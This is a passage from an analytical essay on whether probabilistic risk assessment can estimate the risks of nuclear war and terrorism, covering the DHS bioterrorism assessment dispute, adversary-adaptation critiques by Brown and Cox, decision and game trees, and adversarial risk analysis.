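Hellman replies that crude estimates are accurate enough to choose between policies. Even Bundy's 0.015% a year is about 15,000 times the one in 100 million a year that would make relying on deterrence forever look safe. But Bundy's and Kennedy's estimates differ by a factor of 50, so they can't show whether the risk has doubled since last year.

Hellman's other reply is that analysts who trace how a war might start find dangers that people have neglected. One is a leader impaired by alcohol or drugs. On October 11, 1973, during a war in the Middle East, the British prime minister asked to speak to Nixon by telephone. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, told his assistant to refuse because Nixon had been "loaded" when Kissinger last talked to him. Hellman also describes the heavy doses of amphetamines that Kennedy received from his doctor.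 Such impairment is a common-cause failure because it can worsen every decision the leader makes in a crisis. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of those decisions as if they were independent would miss this.

Hellman also cites George Apostolakis, an MIT professor and former NRC commissioner, who has observed that every new application of PRA meets skepticism at first and gains acceptance as it improves. This is encouraging but does not show that the same will happen with deterrence. Reactor analysts gained credibility partly because they could keep collecting data on pumps and valves, and because the accident at Three Mile Island let others compare their warnings with a real event. The comparable test for estimates of nuclear risk would be a nuclear war, which the analysts are trying to prevent. An estimate can also gain acceptance before it is accurate, as the uncritical citations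 of the Lugar survey suggest.

Scouras is more cautious. He calls PRA "far less mature" for problems in which people adapt and their possible decisions cannot be listed in advance. He recommends combining four approaches. Historians would study past crises and near misses, experts would supply judgments that the records cannot, and analysts would use PRA to lay out the paths to war and complex-systems models to look for interactions that the other three approaches miss. He argues that even a very wide range of answers would be useful, because it would show that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the risk is low.

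Combining the four approaches makes mistakes easier to spot, but their estimates are not independent. The approaches all draw on the same few crises, and Scouras says that expert judgment underlies almost all of them. If the experts misunderstand how leaders behave, all four estimates may be wrong together. Scouras also proposes several separate studies, so that nobody can simply repeat one study's result, but these would share the same weakness.

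Scouras suggests that a full assessment might cost about $10 million, and says it has not happened largely because no government agency is responsible for the question. If estimating the total risk proves impossible, he would still value more modest results, such as a minimum figure or a judgment about whether the risk is rising or falling. He also considers the objection that governments may be better off not knowing. If an official study found the risk unacceptably high and there was no alternative to deterrence, the finding might weaken deterrence. Scouras thinks governments could respond by looking for a less risky form of it. But if leaders would behave differently after reading the estimate, analysts would have to predict that response too, along with any response from enemies if the estimate were published.

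## Adversaries who read, learn and adapt

Terrorism analysts have argued for years about what happens to a risk estimate when an enemy responds to it. The dispute grew out of the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks, when there were far more possible targets than the US government could afford to protect, and officials wanted a common measure for ranking them.

The usual measure multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write it this way:

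Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

Threat, P(A), is the probability of an attack. Vulnerability, P(S | A), is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. Consequence, C, is the loss from a successful attack, in deaths or money. A port with a 1% annual chance of attack, where one attack in five would succeed and kill 5,000 people, has a risk of 0.01 × 0.2 × 5,000, or 10 expected deaths a year. A stadium with a 2% annual chance of attack, where one attack in ten would succeed and kill 2,000 people, has a risk of 4 expected deaths a year, so the port should get protection first.

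In the toy reactor, the rate of pipe breaks corresponds to threat, and the chance that both pumps fail corresponds to vulnerability. Adding a pump does not change how often the pipe breaks. But a terrorist group may turn to the stadium because the port has hired more guards, so reducing the port's vulnerability can change the threat to both places.

### The bioterrorism assessment

In April 2004, President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons to guide spending on research and preparedness. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compared three methods in early 2005 and chose one based mainly on PRA. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a contractor, did the work, and DHS completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006.

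*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how the DHS assessment worked. Its event tree ran from the terrorists' decision to begin an attack, through their choice of target and pathogen, to the resulting deaths and illnesses. Dozens of biological weapons experts supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' choices. The consequences were estimated with disease models. DHS then ranked 28 agents, 27 of them natural pathogens and one an engineered, drug-resistant anthrax, by the risk each posed.

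At DHS's request, the National Research Council appointed a committee to review the assessment, led by Gregory Parnell, a systems engineer at West Point. In 2008 the committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Some of its criticisms resembled those Lewis's group had made of the reactor study thirty years earlier. It said the disease models were more detailed than the data could support, and it reported mathematical errors. DHS had also published only relative risks, so readers could see that one agent ranked above another but not whether either risk was large.

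The committee objected mainly that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like storms or pump failures. In its view, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst would start from what the terrorists want, what they can do and what defenses they can see, and work out which attack they would choose. The experts had based their probabilities on past events, although terrorists look ahead for weaknesses. The committee also wanted DHS to drop the stage covering repeated attacks, because every assumption in the model would change after a first attack.

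Parnell and colleagues illustrate the problem with September 11. Experts asked beforehand would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as its target and airliners as its weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. Rasmussen's team also multiplied small probabilities, which is sound in itself, and thousands of unlikely paths can add up to a substantial total. The mistake would have been to treat the two choices as independent. Al-Qaeda was looking for a combination that worked, and that purpose linked the choices, much as a flooded room links the failures of two pumps. If each choice had a probability of one in 100, independence would put the pair at one in 10,000. But if al-Qaeda would have picked airliners half the time once it had settled on the towers, the pair had a probability of one in 200, fifty times higher.

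An event tree can represent such links, and the committee told DHS to use models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees.

DHS (2008) disputed most of this in a technical review of the committee's draft. It said that its analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the probabilities already accounted for the adversary's intelligence. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had defended that idea at a meeting in February 2007. DHS acknowledged only one real mathematical mistake and said that it had not affected the results. A simpler analysis that DHS had run in parallel agreed with 75% to 80% of the ranking. The committee's interim report, the National Research Council's *Methodological Improvements to the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Agent Risk Analysis* (2007), had called the method "adequate but incomplete".

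DHS also objected to the committee's alternative models, in which terrorists always choose the attack that does the most damage. Biological attacks involve many steps with unintuitive effects, and the US government could not always predict the results even after a decade of modeling. Terrorists would choose the attack they believed would do the most damage, and nobody had good data on what they believed.

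Pollock was right that an expert can take a terrorist's reasoning into account and still report a single probability, but the reasoning then stays in the expert's head. If DHS buys a vaccine against one pathogen, terrorists should become less likely to choose it and more likely to choose some of the other 27. Analysts can rerun a model of the terrorists' choice with the vaccine included. Without such a model, DHS would have to ask its experts to judge all 28 pathogens again for every defense it was considering. DHS wanted the assessment so that it could compare such purchases. It publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

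### The case for ordinary probabilities

Ezell and colleagues were not neutral, and they wrote their article partly to answer the committee. Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, and Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt had polled risk experts for the department's rebuttal. Gerald Brown, who later led the criticism of their article, had also been involved, as a member of Parnell's committee.

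Ezell and colleagues treat every probability as a degree of belief, the same interpretation behind Booker's betting tickets. On this view, an engineer who gives a pump a one in 100 chance of failing and an intelligence analyst who gives a group a one in 100 chance of attacking are making the same kind of statement, based on different amounts of evidence.

Governments already act on such beliefs, and Ezell and colleagues argue that expressing them in words is worse than using numbers. In 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told the State Department that he had meant odds of 65-35 in favor, much higher than the department had understood. Kent then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 80-20 in favor to 80-20 against.

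To account for adaptation, Ezell and colleagues would have analysts estimate baseline probabilities from the present defenses and what is known of the terrorists' motives and abilities, then estimate them again when the government adds a defense. Equipment that protects airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, for example, should make terrorists less likely to try such missiles. Since it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defense, Ezell and colleagues would show officials the revised figures alongside the baseline. They write that all probabilities depend on the analyst's present knowledge, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and machines.

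The argument can cover an attacker who knows something the analyst does not. For example, an analyst might think there is a 30% chance that a group has an accomplice working at the port. With an accomplice the group would attack the port 80% of the time, and without one 10% of the time. The analyst's probability of an attack is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. The group knows whether it has an accomplice, but 31% is still a fair summary of what the analyst has reason to believe. An engineer treats a pump that might have a hidden crack the same way.

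Ezell and colleagues make more modest claims for the method than their critics sometimes suggest. They call the probability of attack the hardest factor to estimate and the formula "a useful first-order indicator", and say that no single model can cover all of terrorism risk. Experts find it easier to rank likelihoods than to give absolute figures, so Ezell and colleagues propose asking them, for instance, whether an attack with a radioactive "dirty bomb" is more or less likely than one with a homemade nuclear device, given how difficult each would be.

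### Attackers who use the ranking

Brown, who worked on military planning problems at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Louis Anthony Cox, a risk consultant, wrote *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who understands the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably would not work, so he carries out the third. By ranking two attacks as the most likely, the experts have left them with no chance of happening.

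A different attacker has no idea which attack would work and trusts the defender's experts, so he tries the one they rank as most likely to succeed. Their top choice therefore always correctly predicts his attack, even if they picked it at random.

Both sets of experts might have produced the same list for the same reasons. The list's accuracy depended on the attacker's rule for using it, which is not in the formula.

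Keeping a risk ranking secret, as the 2006 assessment originally was, does not fully hide it from terrorists, because defenders who act on it leave traces. The committee assumed that attackers would see large investments in defense. An attacker who sees which ports have new scanners can guess much of the ranking.

The examples also do not prove that a published estimate must be wrong. Suppose terrorists would attack a port with a probability of 50% if DHS published nothing, and each percentage point in a published estimate lowers that probability by a quarter of a point. Publishing 50% would lower the true probability to 37.5%, making the estimate too high, but publishing 40% would lower it to exactly 40%. When attackers respond gradually, some estimate will always be correct once published, but analysts can find it only if they know how attackers respond. Brown and Cox's first attacker always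 chooses whichever attack is ranked third, so no ranking of the five can be right, although any ranking is right for their second attacker.

Attackers who know nothing about the estimate can also make the formula wrong by waiting for a good day to strike. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success that day reaches some minimum level. A guard post might be fully staffed nine days out of ten, when an attack would succeed 10% of the time, and short of staff on the tenth, when it would succeed 90% of the time. The average vulnerability over all days is 18%. That figure is right for an attacker who picks a day at random, but one who waits for the short-staffed day succeeds 90% of the time, five times as often as the analyst expects. The phrase "given that it occurs" in the definition of vulnerability leaves out why the attack occurs on that day, which matters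 less for a reactor because a pipe break is not timed to coincide with both pumps being out for repair.

### Data that point the wrong way

In Brown and Cox's most surprising example, no estimate is published, and the defender has records of 2,111 past attacks of two types, A and B, but can afford better protection against only one. Attack A succeeded 46% of the time and attack B 11%, so the defender's expert recommends protecting against A. The attackers know that some of them are well-trained elite members and the rest are ordinary ones, but the records don't include this.

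| Who attacked | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works better than attack A for both elite and ordinary members, yet looks four times worse when the two groups are combined. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because elite members carried out nearly all the A attacks and ordinary members nearly all the B attacks. The bottom row mostly reflects who carried out each attack, so it is little help in judging which defenses are weaker.

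Acting on the bottom row could make things much worse. In the extreme case, new defenses make A impossible and all 2,111 attacks shift to B. The expert would expect successes to fall from 615 to about 230, based on the 11% in the bottom row. But the 1,011 elite attacks would succeed about 919 times and the 1,100 ordinary ones 110 times, for a total of 1,029. Blocking B instead would shift all the attacks to A, where about 560 would succeed.

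It is odd that elite members tried B only 11 times in 1,011 if it works so well for them. Brown and Cox say that the attackers' past choices reflected their knowledge of opportunities, costs and constraints. Perhaps chances to carry out B rarely come up, or perhaps it does less damage. If chances are rare, the elite members could not all switch to B, and the number of successes would rise much less than forecast. The table alone shows that pooled records can reverse the true order of two weaknesses, but the forecast also depends on the attackers being free to switch.

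Pooled records can mislead reactor analysts in the same way, for example when they mix reactor valves with valves from chemical plants. But an engineer can find out where each valve came from, and valves stay where they are installed. Attackers hide their differences and can reassign their best people after the defender changes something.

### What a counterexample can refute

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in the journal with a one-page *Letter to the Editor*. In passages that Brown and Cox quote, Ezell and Collins objected that their critics had only repackaged limitations that Ezell's own article had already admitted. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. They also said that the critics' "simple toy examples" came with no proof that the recommended methods would work on real problems.

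Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. In the port example, the analyst could average over two cases because he had thought of the accomplice. In the example of attacks A and B, the expert does not know that there are two kinds of attacker, and could not discover this by thinking carefully about the 46% and 11%. Even when the analyst has thought of every case, an averaged probability may be a poor guide to spending. Brown and Cox show this with an attacker who researches two plans before choosing one, and their example works even if the defender's estimates stay secret.

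Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can always state a coherent probability, and that it means the same thing for a terrorist as for a pump. Brown and Cox are also right that two coherent people with different information will hold different probabilities, and that the attacker acts on his own probability, not the analyst's. An engineer's ignorance of a crack in a pump is different, because the pump does not act on information about the crack.

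Brown and Cox defended their toy examples by arguing that a single counterexample, however small, disproves a general claim. That is enough to refute the claim that conditioning on present knowledge works as well for terrorists as for machines. It does much less damage to the claim that the formula is a useful first indicator, because a useful indicator can sometimes rank two targets in the wrong order. Neither side had data on how often the formula does this with real attackers. Brown and Cox thought this lack of data counted against the formula, because nobody had shown that it did better than chance and DHS was already using it to spend public money.

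Ezell had cited a warning system for international crises, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as some evidence that conflict can be forecast well. The system's targets were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted a 2010 evaluation of the system, which reported that very simple models came close to those targets. These models mostly predicted that conditions in a country would stay the same, so they missed every outbreak and every end of a conflict. Similarly, anyone who had predicted "no nuclear war" each January since 1955 would have a perfect record.

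### Rivals who both want to avoid the war

In the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2008 report, the review committee assumes in its models that the attacker wants to maximize whatever the defender wants to minimize. Game theorists call such a contest zero-sum, because one side's loss is the other's gain. The committee supports this assumption with a captured al-Qaeda training manual, and adds that if a group wants something else, the defender does better than the model predicts.

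Washington and Moscow have adapted their plans to each other for more than 70 years, but nuclear deterrence is not zero-sum, because a nuclear war would be a disaster for both. JASON's study of catastrophic terrorism for the Department of Defense discusses such cases in a section headed "Non-zero sum is different".

Against terrorists, a defender gains by reducing vulnerability or consequence, unless the attackers switch to a better option. Between nuclear states, each side's vulnerability helps keep the other from feeling threatened. If the chance of war is 0.1% a year and a war would kill 100 million people, expected deaths are 100,000 a year. A missile defense that would save half of those people cuts the figure to 50,000 if the chance of war stays the same. But if the rival fears losing its power to retaliate and becomes more likely to strike first, and the chance of war triples as a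 result, the figure rises to 150,000. An analyst who multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence with the threat held fixed assumes that the rival would not react.

A terrorist gains from knowing things that the defender does not, but in a nuclear crisis one side's ignorance can kill people on both sides. A fault in a Russian warning system, for example, endangers Americans as much as Russians. Each government therefore has reasons to tell the other some of the truth, which is why Washington and Moscow set up the hotline and later agreed to announce missile tests in advance. These measures are also less likely than defenses against terrorism to shift the danger elsewhere, because neither side is looking for another way to start a war. Both sides still keep some secrets, such as where their submarines are.

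Brown and Cox's point about missing knowledge also applies to deterrence, because it does not depend on hostility. An American analyst in October 1962 could have given a coherent probability that a Soviet submarine captain would start a nuclear war. It would have been close to zero, because the analyst would have had no reason to think the submarine carried a nuclear weapon.

The lesson of the pooled table also applies to nuclear crises, because leaders choose which crises to enter and when to make threats. Presidents may threaten to use nuclear weapons mostly when they already expect the other side to back down. Crises with such threats might therefore end peacefully more often than others, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that threats are safe. A president who followed that analyst's advice and threatened a more determined opponent would be in the same position as the defender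 who drove the elite attackers to B.

Estimates of nuclear risk, like rankings of terrorist attacks, can change the risks they describe, but for nuclear risk that can be a good result. If DHS spends money protecting the targets it ranks highest and terrorists attack elsewhere, the ranking has failed. If a government were alarmed by Hellman's estimate of 1% a year and made war less likely, his estimate would also become wrong, but he would welcome that. The possibility of such a response is an objection to using the figure as a forecast but a reason to publish it.

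Brown and Cox's second attacker makes the ranking true by trusting it. Self-fulfilling estimates are more dangerous between nuclear rivals, whose fear of each other can make a forecast of war come true. A government that believes its rival is likely to strike first in the next crisis may shorten its own launch procedures. The rival sees this, concludes that it has less time than it thought, and does the same.

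The contrast between terrorists and states has limits. A leader who raises the risk of war to win concessions, as Schelling described, does not want war but will look for the move that frightens the rival most. A state that had decided war was unavoidable would, like Brown and Cox's patient attacker, wait for a good time to attack, such as a day when it knew the other side's forces were off alert.

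Terrorists could also stage a nuclear attack that one nuclear state would blame on another. In Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, such an attack coincides with a crisis only by chance, about one time in 650, but a group that wanted to start a war would try to wait for a crisis. Few groups could wait long enough, because such crises come less than once in 30 years in the model, but the chance of an overlap would still depend on how patient the group was and whether a smaller crisis would be enough.

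## Models that represent the adversary's choices

The National Research Council's committee wanted the probability of an attack to come from an analysis of the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox's example of an attacker with two plans shows what this analysis involves and how much the best defense depends on factors the usual formula leaves out.

### An attacker who does research

Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can carry out only one of two plans, A or B, such as attacks on two port cities. Both sides know at the start that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an unprotected port kills a million people. The defender can spend his whole budget on one port, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths at either port to 200,000. Neither choice makes an attack less likely to succeed.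 The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks the plan he thinks is more likely to work.

The adversary may be able to find out for certain whether a plan will work before choosing one. If he can test neither plan, he chooses B, and guarding B heavily leaves 60,000 expected deaths (0.6 × 100,000).

Now suppose the adversary can test B but not A. There is a 60% chance he learns that B will work and carries it out. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3, so A succeeds 12% of the time overall. Guarding B heavily then results in 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 0.72 × 200,000 = 144,000 from guarding both ports lightly.

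Brown and Cox assume that an adversary who can test both plans carries out A whenever it will work (30% of the time) and B when only B will work (0.7 × 0.6, or 42% of the time).

| Expected deaths | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test only B | Attacker can test both | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 | 612,000 |
| Guard B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 | 342,000 |
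| Guard both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst using only the defender's information would predict an attack on B and guard it heavily. That is the best defense if the attacker can test neither plan, but the wrong one if he can test B or both. The defender's figures of 0.3 and 0.6 are correct in every column, so the defender would not benefit from better experts on ports and instead needs to know what the attacker can find out.

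Some research does not change the attacker's choice. Suppose his tests can only move his estimate for B to 0.8 or 0.4, and his estimate for A to 0.35 or 0.25. His lowest possible estimate for B is still higher than his highest for A, so he always chooses B. The defender can then ignore the research, although it has made the attacker better informed.

The figure of 342,000 depends on the attacker choosing A when both plans would work. If he chose B instead, guarding B heavily would leave 180,000 expected deaths, still more than guarding both would.

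An attacker who can test both plans attacks least often but causes more expected deaths than one who can test nothing. With the best defense in each case, expected deaths are 144,000 against the first and 60,000 against the second. Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest against the attacker who can test both plans, because he calls off the attack 28% of the time. But testing makes him give up some attacks that would have failed anyway, and it raises his chance of success from 60% to 72%.

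### Decision trees and game trees

An event tree can represent this attacker if the analyst adds decision nodes to its chance nodes. Probabilities determine what happens at a chance node, such as whether a pump starts or fails. At a decision node, somebody picks the branch that is best for him, given what he knows by then. The analyst works backward from the ends of the tree, finding the best choice at each decision node. For the attacker who can test B, the test result is a chance node, followed by his choice of plan. The calculation then produces the 40% probability of an attack on A.

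A game tree also includes the defender's decisions, which is useful when the attacker responds to the defense. Brown and Cox's attacker has no reason to respond because he cares only about success. Suppose instead that he wants to kill as many people as possible, can see the defenses and cannot test either plan. If the defender guards B heavily, attacking B would kill 60,000 people on average and attacking A would kill 300,000, so he switches to A. If the defender guards both lightly, the attacker's best choice is B, which would kill 120,000 on average. Guarding both lightly is therefore best. This result comes from the change in the attacker's aim, since he has learned nothing about his plans.

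Hiding the defenses helps a little. If the defender secretly guards B heavily one time in five and both ports lightly the rest of the time, either attack kills 108,000 people on average. If the attacker also chooses A one time in five, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

To calculate an equilibrium, an analyst normally has to assume that each side knows what the other wants and believes, and knows that the other knows. Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* gives this assumption as the main objection to using game theory against terrorists, who conceal their aims. Game theorists can relax it by giving each player private information, but both players must still start from the same probabilities about what that information might be.

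A game may also have several equilibria. In Schelling's case of two nuclear rivals who would each strike first only if they expected the other to, both wait in one equilibrium and both try to strike in another. Analysts of deterrence most want to know which one will occur, but the payoffs alone do not show this.

### A decision tree for nuclear escalation

In *Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use* (2018), Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, applied a tree of this kind to a war between two imaginary nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In their scenario, Red wants to seize land from an ally of Blue. Blue has larger forces overall but needs weeks to bring them in.

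The tree follows Red's decisions. Red decides whether to mobilize, watches Blue's reaction and then decides whether to attack. If Blue has fully mobilized, Red's attack has a 30% chance of overrunning Blue's forces and a 70% chance of stalling. If the attack stalls, Red can send more conventional forces, use a tactical nuclear weapon (one meant for the battlefield) or give up. Blue's moves are chance nodes, with probabilities that represent what Red expects. For example, Red thinks there is a 1% chance that Blue would respond with a nuclear weapon if its forces were overrun at the start.

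Red chooses the option with the smallest expected loss. Its losses have four parts: military casualties, lost credibility at home, lost credibility abroad and the risk of nuclear escalation, which it takes if it fires a second nuclear weapon. To weigh these against each other, the modelers interviewed Jacek Durkalec, an expert on deterrence, who stood in for Red's leaders. He judged that they would find a complete loss of credibility abroad as bad as 20,000 casualties, and taking the risk of nuclear escalation as bad as 30,000. He equated a moderate loss of credibility at home with 12,500 casualties. A moderate loss was scored as half of the maximum, so a complete loss is as bad as 25,000.

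These answers explain why Red might attack at all. Because of unrest and a stagnant economy, its leaders start with 30% of the maximum loss of credibility at home. On Durkalec's scale, that is as bad as 7,500 casualties, so they face a loss even if they do nothing. The scale has no entry for civilian deaths.

The modelers considered the weights the most speculative part of the model, so they tried combinations across the whole range of possible values and counted how often each choice was best for Red. At a point where Blue's reinforcements have stopped a successful Red advance, using a nuclear weapon was best for Red in only about 0.2% of the combinations. The modelers then changed Blue's policy and counted again.

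| Change to Blue's policy | Effect on Red's choices at that point |
|---|---|
| Promise never to use nuclear weapons first | Sends more conventional forces in about 8% more of the range, gives up in about 8% less |
| Have no nuclear weapons | The same shift, about 12% |
| Have only submarine-launched ballistic missiles | The opposite shift, about 9% |
| Have no air-launched cruise missiles or gravity bombs | No change |

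None of these changes affected how often Red used a nuclear weapon. Edmunds and colleagues were cautious about the results for particular weapons because weapons in the tree differ only in how likely Blue is to use them, how likely they are to reach the target and whether their yield is high or low.

The percentages are shares of the possible weightings, not probabilities that Red will take a given action. A weighting no real leader would hold counts as much as a plausible one. The result for the promise not to strike first also depends on how the modelers represented the promise. They set Blue's chance of using a nuclear weapon first to zero and changed nothing else, so the promise could only make aggression less risky for Red. In Schelling's account, such a promise might also calm a rival who feared that Blue was about to strike. The tree does not model Blue's reasoning, so the modelers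 have to decide which of Red's beliefs a promise would change.

Hellman had to estimate directly how likely the use of a nuclear weapon was in a crisis, and chose 10% to 50%. In the Red–Blue tree, analysts estimate what Red wants and expects, then calculate what it would do. This still requires judgment, and one expert supplied the example values for the tree's 80 variables. But another expert who disagrees can change a particular value and see whether Red's choice changes, which isn't possible with a single direct estimate like Hellman's. The tree can't be used on its own to calculate an annual risk of war, because it begins with Red already considering an invasion.

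### Planning for the worst attack

Some analysts avoid estimating the attacker's goals by assuming that he will do as much damage as he can. They then look for the defense that minimizes the damage he can do. Rios and Rios Insua credit several models of this kind to Brown, Carlyle, Wood and Salmerón. The simplest have two steps, in which the defender chooses a defense and the attacker then makes the most damaging attack against it. Others add a third step, in which the defender responds to the attack as well as possible.

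The third step matters for networks such as a power grid, where operators can reroute around damage. Suppose substation 1 serves 100,000 homes, but operators can reroute power to all except 10,000 of them. Substation 2 serves 40,000 homes and has no alternative route. An analyst who looked only at size would protect substation 1, even though losing substation 2 would leave four times as many homes without power. Brown and Cox recommend including the operators' response when analyzing infrastructure, and say that the US military uses this approach. They object that analysts who were applying PRA to terrorism treated targets one at a time and did not represent how the network functions.

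These models need a list of what the attacker can do and a good account of how the system works, but they don't need a probability that he will attack. Engineers can supply much of this information for a power grid. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) points out that opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating than the models assume, so a defender may pay for protection he does not need. The models also consider only the attacks on the analyst's list, and an attack that nobody thought of could be worse than any of them.

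The approach fits nuclear deterrence poorly. The worst attack a large nuclear power could make is an all-out strike, and no available defense would reduce the losses to a tolerable level. A model that assumes the rival wants such an attack also leaves out the rival's fear of retaliation, which is the main thing that prevents one.

### A probability for every kind of attacker

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) introduced a method of the same name that falls between guessing the attacker's choice and assuming the worst. The analyst takes the defender's side and expresses her uncertainty about the attacker's goals, knowledge and way of reasoning as probability distributions. A computer then draws one possible attacker from these distributions, works out what he would do against a given defense and repeats this thousands of times. If 40% of the simulated attackers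 choose plan A, the analyst assigns plan A a probability of 40% against that defense.

The defender picks the defense *d* that minimizes

Expected loss = Σ P(*a* | *d*) × L(*d*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the possible attacks *a*, and L(*d*, *a*) is the average loss when the attacker, facing that defense, has chosen that attack. The main change from threat times vulnerability times consequence is that the probability of an attack now depends on the defense. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) gives this dependence as the reason why the simple formula is not enough against an opponent who is watching.

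In the two-plan example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker can test neither plan, a 20% chance that he can test only B and a 10% chance that he can test both. Guarding B heavily then leaves about 112,000 expected deaths and guarding both leaves about 127,000, so the defender should guard B heavily. If the defender instead puts those chances at 50%, 30% and 20%, guarding B heavily leaves about 152,000 expected deaths and guarding both leaves about 132,000, so the defender should guard both.

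The defender may also be unsure what the attacker wants. Suppose the chances are still 70%, 20% and 10%, but the attacker might be someone who can see the defenses and wants to kill as many people as possible. Against that attacker, guarding B heavily would leave about 304,000 expected deaths, because the attacker would usually choose A. A probability of only 8% that the attacker is of this kind is enough to make guarding both ports the better choice. Intelligence about the attacker's aims may therefore be worth more to the defender than another study of port B.

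Rios and Rios Insua describe an earlier, simpler method, proposed by Paté-Cornell and Guikema, that makes the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value for the attacker. Under this rule, Brown and Cox's attacker, who values B twice as much as A, would choose B two times in three. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who knew B was twice as good would always choose it. They want the uncertainty to come from what the defender does not know about the attacker.

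If neither side can see what the other has done, each has to guess. In one example, DHS is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. It thinks a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without them. Given the example's costs and benefits, marshals are worthwhile only if the chance of an attempted hijacking is above about 31%. But whether terrorists make an attempt depends on whether they expect marshals, which depends on what they think DHS expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua would continue this chain until the defender has no more information to add, then have her assign probabilities that favor no possibility over another and check whether changing them changes the advice. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

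Adversarial risk analysis combines ideas from both sides of the dispute about terrorism risk. It treats probabilities as degrees of belief, as Ezell and colleagues do, and calculates the probability of an attack from the attacker's choices, as the National Research Council's committee wanted. It also models the attacker's reasoning explicitly, so DHS could rerun the model when it bought a vaccine.

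However, this method does not fully answer Brown and Cox's objection. If it never occurred to the analyst that the attacker could test anything, her simulation would contain no such attacker, and she would conclude from it that she should guard B. Banks and colleagues also say that the attacker's probable action is the hardest quantity to obtain, and that every way of obtaining it takes significant effort.

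Evidence about how well such models predict is scarce. The National Academies committee describes a related model by Kucik and Paté-Cornell of the conflict between the Philippine government and a terrorist group on the island of Mindanao. The modelers simulated both sides' decisions over three years and compared the results with what had happened. The committee thinks a similar model of a nuclear conflict between states is possible, but analysts would have no nuclear war to compare its results with.

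### Choosing without one set of probabilities

Brown and Cox's own remedy is for the defender to list the attack probabilities that are consistent with what he knows, which they call an uncertainty set. He doesn't have to say how likely each kind of attacker is. In the two-plan example, the set has three members. The chances of attacks on A and B are 0% and 100% if the attacker can test neither plan, 40% and 60% if he can test only B, and 30% and 42% if he can test both. The defender then makes a robust choice, which is the option whose worst result across the set is least bad. As the last column of the first table shows, that option is to guard both ports lightly, with a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths.

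If the attacker cannot test his plans, guarding both leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding only B. A defender who was 99% sure that the attacker cannot test his plans, and saw a 1% chance that he can test both, would expect about 63,000 deaths from guarding only B and 120,000 from guarding both. Under robust choice, the defender would still guard both, because the method ignores how likely the worst case is. Robust choice is easiest to justify when the worst cases are plausible and protecting against them sacrifices little in other cases.

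The answer also depends on which possibilities the set includes. Suppose the defender cannot rule out that splitting the budget between two ports would achieve nothing at either. The worst case for guarding both is then 720,000 expected deaths, and the robust choice switches to guarding B heavily. Deciding which possibilities are too remote to include still requires a judgment about probability.

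Robust choice can be applied to nuclear policy if the set includes the rival's possible reactions. The missile defense in the earlier example would cut expected deaths from 100,000 a year to 50,000 if the rival did not react, but raise them to 150,000 if the rival did, so the robust choice is not to build it. A government that estimated probabilities instead would build the defense if it thought the chance of that reaction was below one half.

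### What the National Academies concluded

In 2023 the National Academies committee judged PRA suitable for some problems with adversaries, including terrorists' routes to a nuclear weapon. But it doubted that an estimate of the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism would be much use for policy. Past examples are rare, the possible scenarios are numerous and depend on one another, and much of the available evidence is expert judgment about what people intend.

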